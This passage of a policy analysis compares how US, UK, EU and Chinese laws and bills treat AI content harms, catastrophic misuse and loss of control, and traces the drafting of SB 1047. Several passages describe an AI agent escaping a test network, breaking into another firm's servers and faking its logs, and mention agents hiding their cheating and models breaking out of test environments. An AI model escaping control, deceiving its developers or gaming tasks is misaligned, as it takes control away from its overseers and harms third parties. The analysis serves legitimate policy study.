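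Vance did leave some room for this. Hodges's sympathetic account, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), quotes him as saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting regulation that was both "speech-limiting" and risk-averse. Those are separate objections, and only the second could be raised against a law requiring tests for self-copying.

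Vance argued against regulation mostly on economic grounds, talking about start-ups, compliance costs, computer chips and electricity. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but building power plants and chip factories would (The Washington Times, 2025). He would probably have opposed strict rules for AI developers even if Gemini had never generated inaccurate images of George Washington.

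### Britain drops "safety" and keeps loss of control

Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's Technology Secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and don't decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He added that they were scientists and that he didn't think they should be politicians.

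Kyle kept loss of control among the institute's concerns. He said the scientists wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control" and how it could be used in weapons and hacking. He added that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

The UK Government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. It does quote Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

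Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. The announcement also included a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic. Officials are unlikely to have arranged all this in three days, which makes it less likely that they chose the name to please Vance. They may have anticipated the change of mood in Washington, but nothing Kyle said in public confirms that.

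The institute still did some work on content. One job of the new team was to find ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse, which is clearly a content problem. Kyle had removed the politically contested work on bias and speech but kept work against material that almost nobody defends. Vance had made much the same distinction in Paris.

Some people thought Kyle should have kept the agency's focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

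In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. So the government was still working on bias, but the institute that tests the most advanced models no longer focused on it.

The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the turn towards defence. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities, so putting them into national security systems could threaten national security. If so, "security" is open to the same complaint as "safety", because a policy called "security" can make people less secure.

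### The American institute becomes CAISI

In March 2025 Jordan widened his inquiry to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes letters asking for communications with the Biden administration about content moderation. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls the letters subpoenas and says Jordan wanted anything about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Nelson or Birtwistle would see a company working on those problems as making its product safer, but the committee wanted to know whether the company had been helping the government censor people.

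The US AI Safety Institute was already in trouble. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on threatened cuts at its parent agency, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gutting the institute might suit the administration's preference for innovation and Donald Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies, but it would not fit well with the views of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

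NIST also rewrote its agreement with the institute's outside partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report, says NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". NIST also removed references to labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin.

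This is the best evidence that the attendee in 2024 had been right to worry. Whoever edited the agreement deleted the terms for work on catastrophe and work on fairness, apparently treating the two as the same thing. The edit shows that these terms had become unwelcome, but not whether any scientist stopped studying loss of control.

On 3 June Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no example of the institute censoring anything. He also promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards" and that their systems would remain secure under "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory".

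CAISI kept much of the testing. It would evaluate AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for covert malicious behaviour in systems from rival countries. Loss of control wasn't in the statement. The words "such as" allow for other risks, but loss of control fit awkwardly under "demonstrable" in June 2025, because people had mostly seen it in staged experiments.

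Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had survived under a new name. MacKenzie credited support from both parties.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

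In the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, although it did so for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. That hypothetical apocalypse is the only catastrophe the order mentions.

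The second example is a complaint about racial bias, and many people who support rules against bias would presumably object to that model too. The two sides partly agree that an AI system should treat people equally, but they look for unequal treatment in different places and don't trust each other to fix it.

The order covers only what the government buys. Federal agencies may buy only large language models whose developers follow the principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

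Deciding which answers count as neutral is also a form of content moderation. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) says the order encourages technology companies to censor their chatbots and compares it to China's state-driven approach.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on the same day. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), NIST was to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. But the plan also proposed a research programme on AI control systems and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the programme with help from CAISI.

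The plan's reasoning is close to what researchers who fear losing control of AI have been telling governments. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan's stated concern is the use of such models in defence, where lives are at stake, rather than extinction, but research on control could help with both.

The plan also gave CAISI the job of testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Kyle had taken free speech off his institute's list five months earlier.

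### Did the confusion do any damage?

None of these steps openly cut research on loss of control.

| Step | What it did about speech or bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's inquiries, 2024 and 2025 | Sought evidence of government pressure to censor AI | Not the subject |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Opposed ideological bias and censorship | Not among his four points |
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Removed bias and free speech from the institute's focus | Kept |
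| NIST's partner agreement, 2025 | Replaced fairness with "ideological bias" | Unclear, though "AI safety" disappeared |
| US renaming, June 2025 | Condemned censorship | Not mentioned |
| "Woke AI" order, July 2025 | Required neutral models in government | Not mentioned |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Removed misinformation and DEI from NIST's guide | Proposed research on control |

The NIST agreement and Lutnick's remark about censorship are good evidence that American officials had come to associate safety with speech codes. Some people think this confusion reduced political support for catastrophe research, but the evidence doesn't include a grant, a job or a vote that researchers on loss of control lost because of it. The administration also disliked regulation and Joe Biden's policies, and either could explain the threatened cuts even if Gemini played no part.

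Others think that separating security from speech protected the research. The best evidence for this view comes from Britain, where Kyle named loss of control when he removed bias, and the government's fund for alignment research later grew. In the United States, an institute that had seemed at risk in February was still running tests in June. MacKenzie attributes this to support from both parties, which may be explanation enough. That support may have been easier to keep once the institute was clearly focused on weapons and hacking.

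These two views are more compatible than they look. If the research needed protecting from an argument about speech, then its association with speech had put it in danger. The views differ mainly over whether that danger passed.

The separation has partly lasted. A March 2026 White House framework lists national security concerns about advanced models and the prevention of censorship as separate topics for Congress (DLA Piper, 2026). Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) welcomed the idea of letting Americans seek redress if a federal agency dictated what an AI platform tells them, but found it ironic because the administration had recently tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and designated the company a supply chain risk when it refused.

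In May 2026 NIST dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations now called the NIST AI Consortium, but the group still covers some of the subjects that word used to include. FedScoop lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and another on the "bias and limitations of generative tools". Bias is back on the agenda, though NIST may now mean ideological bias. No group has loss of control in its name, but the groups on testing and on risks could take it up. That risk has been much easier to call demonstrable since the break-ins of July 2026.

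## Which risks do the laws cover?

People can use "AI safety" to mean anything from preventing extinction to correcting AI-generated pictures of historical figures, but lawmakers usually have to define their terms, so laws are easier to classify than speeches. Most laws cover either content or catastrophe and barely touch the other, with Europe's AI Act as the main exception.

In the table, a "yes" under loss of control means that the law's text covers a model acting outside human control even if no user meant harm. A law can get a "yes" even if it does little about this risk.

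| Law or bill | Content harms | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | No | No | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content, and content unsuitable for children | Only as illegal content, such as terrorist material | No | Services must assess and reduce these risks | In force, with new powers to cover more chatbots |
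| EU AI Act and code of practice | Labels for deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Developers must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Duties on general-purpose models in force since August 2025 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Yes, including political content | Only as forbidden content | No | Providers must prevent, remove and report illegal content | In force since August 2023 |
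| California's SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Developers must publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | Yes | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not its subject | Modelled on SB 53 | Modelled on SB 53 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
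| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No | Yes | Yes | A plan, incident reports, audits and outside assessments | Proposed, and since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Not its subject | Through a power to refuse dangerous models | Through the same power | Developers need approval before release | Proposed on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Not its subject | Through government tests and standards | Yes, including rules on human oversight | Models must meet federal standards | Discussion draft |
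| New York City bills | Deceptive deepfakes | Possibly, through a kill switch | Possibly, through a kill switch | Varies among ten bills | Proposed, with a hearing in October |

### Laws about content

The Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a complaint from the person in it. The law deals with a harm that has already happened to many people, and the case for it doesn't depend on a theory about superintelligence.

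Britain's Online Safety Act covers far more kinds of material, including terrorist content, so it may help a little against catastrophic misuse, for example by making a platform remove instructions for an attack. But the Act regulates services where people share or search for material, and a company can train and test a dangerous model without running such a service.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are also mainly about content. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that incites subversion of the state or promotes terrorism. A provider that finds illegal content must remove it, adjust the model and report it to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment.

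The Chinese measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that escapes from a laboratory before release. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control but isn't binding. China regulates its internet tightly, as Senator Ruben Gallego said, but these measures control what the public sees and don't govern what an agent does in a test.

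### What counts as a catastrophe in California

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

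The model must also do at least one of three things. The weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is a misuse risk because it depends on someone wanting the weapon.

Another clause covers a model that, without anyone meaningfully supervising it, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This includes some misuse, such as when a criminal starts an agent and leaves it to rob banks. It also includes some loss of control, such as when a company's own agent steals money without being told to, in order to finish an innocent task.

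The evasion clause addresses loss of control most clearly. It covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", even if no crime, weapon or malicious customer is involved.

These clauses leave a gap in the coverage of misuse. Suppose a hacker uses a model to shut down a power grid, causing more than 50 deaths. The attack involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the hacker supervises every step, and the model does exactly what the hacker wants. Read literally, none of the three clauses seems to cover this attack. SB 53 would therefore cover hacking by an AI system acting on its own initiative better than hacking by a person who uses one.

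The definition also fits some kinds of loss of control better than others. The passive kind, in which people gradually stop checking an AI system's decisions, could do enormous damage over several years without a "single incident". A June 2026 federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, left out the single-incident requirement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

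SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is sensible, because blocking a chatbot from repeating a library book doesn't stop anyone from reading the book. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a military AI system's lawful operations wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, however dangerous they were.

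The California legislature listed hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among its reasons for passing the law. It described them as possible results of "malicious uses and malfunctions", so it evidently recognized that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. Governments drew a similar distinction in 2023.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The Illinois law is largely modelled on the other two states' laws, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

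### One escape under four laws

Suppose a company tests an unreleased AI agent's hacking ability on a network that is supposed to be isolated. Nobody tells the agent to leave the network, but it finds a flaw, gets onto the internet and breaks into a delivery firm's servers, where it runs for two days before anyone notices. Nobody is hurt, and the delivery firm spends $2 million on repairs.

In California, the developer would have to report this only if it was a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

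- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The escape caused no injuries, and $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold, so only deception could make it reportable. The law excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". The company was testing hacking rather than deception, so this exception probably wouldn't apply, although its lawyers might argue that hiding from defenders is part of hacking.

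The company might therefore have to report the escape if the agent faked its logs to stay free, but not if it left by an unblocked route and recorded everything accurately. This distinction is strange, because the delivery firm would have an intruder on its servers either way. Even if the logs were faked, the company itself would first judge whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

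By this reading, the Hugging Face break-in might have been reportable, because OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating. But people who agree on all the facts could disagree about whether hiding it also made a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't cover an agent that has escaped into a hospital's computers but hasn't deceived its developer or hurt anybody yet.

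According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Harm is fairly easy to establish, and the requirement could keep a state office from wasting a lot of time on trivial errors, such as an agent opening the wrong folder. But an AI escape that does little damage is a valuable warning of worse ones, and aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

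Some of SB 53's other duties would still apply. A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, so if the company had promised to keep such tests off the internet, it might have broken the law by not doing so. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A test may or may not count as internal use.

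SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public records law, so the state might not disclose them to the public. From January 2027, the state's emergency office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information.

New York would probably treat the escape the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident just as California does, so an escape that involves no deception and causes no harm isn't reportable there either. If the agent did deceive its developer in the way the definition requires, the company would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, a shorter deadline than California's.

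The EU's rules look better suited to this case. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. People could disagree about whether $2 million in repairs is serious enough. The code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories are supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the code's examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights.

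Even so, the company might argue that Europe's rules don't cover a model it has never offered there. It also might not have signed the code. Meta refused to, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, though that is the relevant one here.

Britain's Online Safety Act would impose no duty on the developer, because an isolated test network is neither a social media platform nor a search engine. The delivery firm could report the break-in to the police, but that option existed before there were any laws about AI.

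The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would remove the main gap in the state laws. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "loss of control of such model" and the theft of a model's weights are critical safety incidents whether or not anyone gets hurt. The June draft also didn't require actual harm, but it left out deception, which the July text covers.

However, neither the state laws nor the July bill defines "loss of control", which matters more once injury is no longer required. Official definitions differ on how hard the loss must be to reverse, so if the developer regained control of its agent after two days, it could disagree with a regulator about whether it had to report the incident.

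### Plans, audits and approval

A law can cover a risk and still require very little. Publishing a plan is usually the easiest duty to meet. Duties to report incidents, pass an outside audit or get approval for a release give other people a better chance to find out that the plan is bad, or to stop the company.

California requires a large developer's plan to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, and protects unreleased weights from theft. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans, and the enacted text also leaves most of the substance to them. A company could therefore comply with a very lenient threshold, as long as it explained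 the threshold clearly.

Most of SB 53's duties refer to "catastrophic risk" as a whole, so a company could write 40 pages about bioweapon filters in a compliance document and very little about models that evade control. This matters most for loss of control, where companies' existing plans were weak.

The plan must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and a misuse filter doesn't address that. New York has the same requirement, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists risks from internal use among the subjects of the Illinois plans. The July FRONTIER text requires a developer to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but its list of required contents doesn't mention a model circumventing oversight.

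New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Morrison Foerster calls the required plans identical, and they may be in practice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies do what they wrote. The group has a point, since SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but not to pass an audit. However, the law does protect whistleblowers.

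New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of revenue. A fine that size could embarrass a company but probably wouldn't stop it from releasing a valuable model.

The RAISE Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The contacts will be useful if an agent escapes. The requirement resembles a licence, but the state accepts the statement without judging whether the model is safe.

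Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further by requiring independent audits. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the safety plan and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

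The auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit could expose a company that promised to test for self-copying but didn't. It would do less about a company that kept a weak promise, since the auditor assesses compliance and not whether people can control the model.

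Revenue thresholds leave another gap. A laboratory that trained an extremely capable model but sold nothing would not count as a large developer in California or New York, however much it had spent. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety plan. The July FRONTIER text requires a developer to exceed both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company with no sales would not meet that threshold either.

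The EU has enacted the strongest powers so far. Its AI Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, as a large-scale danger to things like public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's introductory text mentions self-replicating models and problems of control alongside bias and disinformation. The code of practice requires signatories always to assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation.

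Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the company to withdraw a model from the market. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act has had at least two versions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

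The July text would create two kinds of outside check. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own plan, much as in Illinois. A licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the plan and the company's other measures were good enough, but only for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

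Under the bill, measures are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Regulators make similar trade-offs for medicines. But the calculation needs a probability, and in New York in October, none of the companies' witnesses could estimate one for the worst case. Letting large benefits excuse large risks is also dangerous. A developer that expects its model to cure several cancers could claim that this outweighs a fairly high chance of disaster, though the people exposed to the disaster might never have agreed to take that chance.

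A verification organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give it a reason to be strict that an ordinary consultant doesn't have. It would still need a reliable way to tell whether a model is under control, and researchers haven't found one yet.

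Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July version of the bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk immediately, although the group expected the system of outside verification to take years to set up. California's reporting duties could have disappeared before anything fully replaced them.

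The newer federal proposals don't override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two rivals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

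The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. Requiring approval is a much stronger measure than requiring a published plan, because a developer that can't justify a release has to wait. But a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent the escape in the example above, which happened during testing.

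The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The delivery firm could seek its $2 million from the developer without showing that anyone had ordered the break-in.

The bill would also let CAISI, the renamed federal testing institute, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The worry is that AI systems will build better AI systems faster than people can check them, and no other law or bill in the table is known to address it as directly.

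Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, before the discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". The three members of Congress proposed civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

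The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. That is a long time when companies release several new models a year. But a new regulator might need about that long to hire people who can evaluate those models, so cutting the delay wouldn't necessarily produce good evaluations sooner.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). One of the New York City bills also concerns a kill switch. A kill switch would work regardless of what users intended, but only on machines the developer can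 still reach.

None of the federal proposals has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). MONITOR and the SAFE draft came later, so their chances are unknown.

### Voluntary federal reviews

While Congress debates, the federal government has relied on arrangements that companies can in theory refuse. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that Trump had signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. It elsewhere called them "cyber reviews", which suggests a focus on hacking. Hacking is relevant to misuse and, to some extent, to loss of control, because an AI agent that can't hack would find it harder to escape.

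By December the system had become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement in effect writes the administration's current approach into law. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An audit could start helping within months, whereas Illinois won't require one until 2028.

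A voluntary system can adapt quickly when the technology changes. But an administration can abandon it without a vote in Congress, and a company under commercial pressure may decide that co-operating is too expensive. Britain has the same problem with AISI.

### Counting state laws by subject

Most American state laws on AI address risks other than catastrophe. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with "most state AI laws and proposed laws", which it describes as focused on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. This is a law firm's general impression, given without totals or a method, and it combines enacted laws with bills that may never pass. It also doesn't separate content rules from rules on, say, hiring software, so it can't show that content moderation dominates.

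Few laws cover catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to impose comprehensive safety and transparency duties on frontier AI developers. The three laws are so similar that someone could reasonably count them as a single policy.

Anyone counting the laws properly would have to settle that question and several others. One state might pass a single law against sexual deepfakes while another amends four parts of its criminal code to the same effect. A simple count would make the second state look four times as concerned. A law that covers both deepfakes and escaped models, like the EU's, would belong in two categories.

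Counting laws is also a poor way to measure their effect. A state law on deceptive advertising might affect thousands of businesses, while SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of developers. But those developers make the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, and they operate nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, without action by Congress.

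## Did the substituted answers shape those laws?

Britain has extended its content rules to more chatbots but has no law on developing dangerous models, while California has a law that names loss of control. British ministers also gave most of the replies that answered a question about catastrophe with content rules. Those replies might help explain the difference in law, or the ministers may have talked about chatbots because their existing law covered them.

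Political scientists use process tracing to look for causes in a single case, by working out what evidence a cause would have left and checking the documents for it. Suppose an executive tells a committee that filters keep AI safe, and the committee drops loss of control from a bill. If the answer caused the change, it came first and the drafters knew about it. Sponsors or staff may have cited it. Successive drafts should cover loss of control less and misuse or content more, and there should be no simpler explanation, such as a campaign about costs.

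Dates count for more than similar wording, which only hints at a cause, because they can rule one out. A memo telling drafters to drop loss of control because a company had filters would nearly settle the question, but none has turned up for California or Britain.

### SB 1047 and the stabbing robot

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, California's first attempt at a catastrophe law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March 2024 version already covered a model that did at least $500 million of damage by acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. Developers who couldn't show that a model was safe also had to be able to shut it down completely.

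Other parts of that version addressed misuse by people better than models acting on their own. Before training a model, a developer had to consider whether "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use its dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer had to consider only whether an individual might, even though releasing a model doesn't make it less likely to act on its own.

The bill also covered only harms that would be much harder to cause without the model. Wiener and the sponsors wanted to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noticed that this might also exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could have picked up a knife instead. In June the committee proposed limiting the exception to publicly available information. It also rewrote the test for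 release to cover harm a model might "cause or enable".

This is the clearest case in California of lawmakers applying a misuse rule to loss of control, where it didn't fit. The error apparently came from ordinary drafting rather than anyone's testimony, and the committee corrected it within three months.

The committee's analysis opens with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned about "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems" and possible extinction. It uses the same words to describe what the bill was meant to prevent, and it also quotes the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei signed.

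The bill already covered loss of control in March, before the employees' letter, so the letter can't have introduced it. The letter may have encouraged the committee to strengthen the wording. If so, the statements whose influence can be traced in California were direct warnings about catastrophe.

### What the companies and Congress wrote

In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told another Assembly committee that it took seriously both large-scale misuse and AI systems that might "act autonomously in destructive ways". It said such abilities were probably coming soon, citing Amodei's Senate testimony from the previous year. A direct answer at a hearing had therefore become part of the record on a state bill.

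Anthropic didn't support the bill as it stood. It wanted to let companies decide what went into their own safety plans and to drop the proposed state agency. Under its proposal, before any harm occurred, the state could act only against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company could be liable.

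That responds directly to the risk. Anthropic was arguing about how strictly the state should enforce the law, and its proposals would have loosened the rules on misuse as much as those on loss of control.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). It named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as examples of critical harm and argued that the federal government should handle them. It suggested that states could work on issues like biased hiring and deepfakes. OpenAI didn't mention loss of control, although it had told the British government ten months earlier that its methods for aligning models would not work for superintelligence.

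OpenAI's letter comes close to substitution because it treats a bill about misuse and autonomous AI as if it covered only misuse, but the letter is mainly about which level of government should regulate. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said it largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, which were already hurting people.

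The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August anyway. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a wider range of crimes by poorly supervised models than the June version. It kept the shutdown requirement and added yearly outside audits from 2026. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

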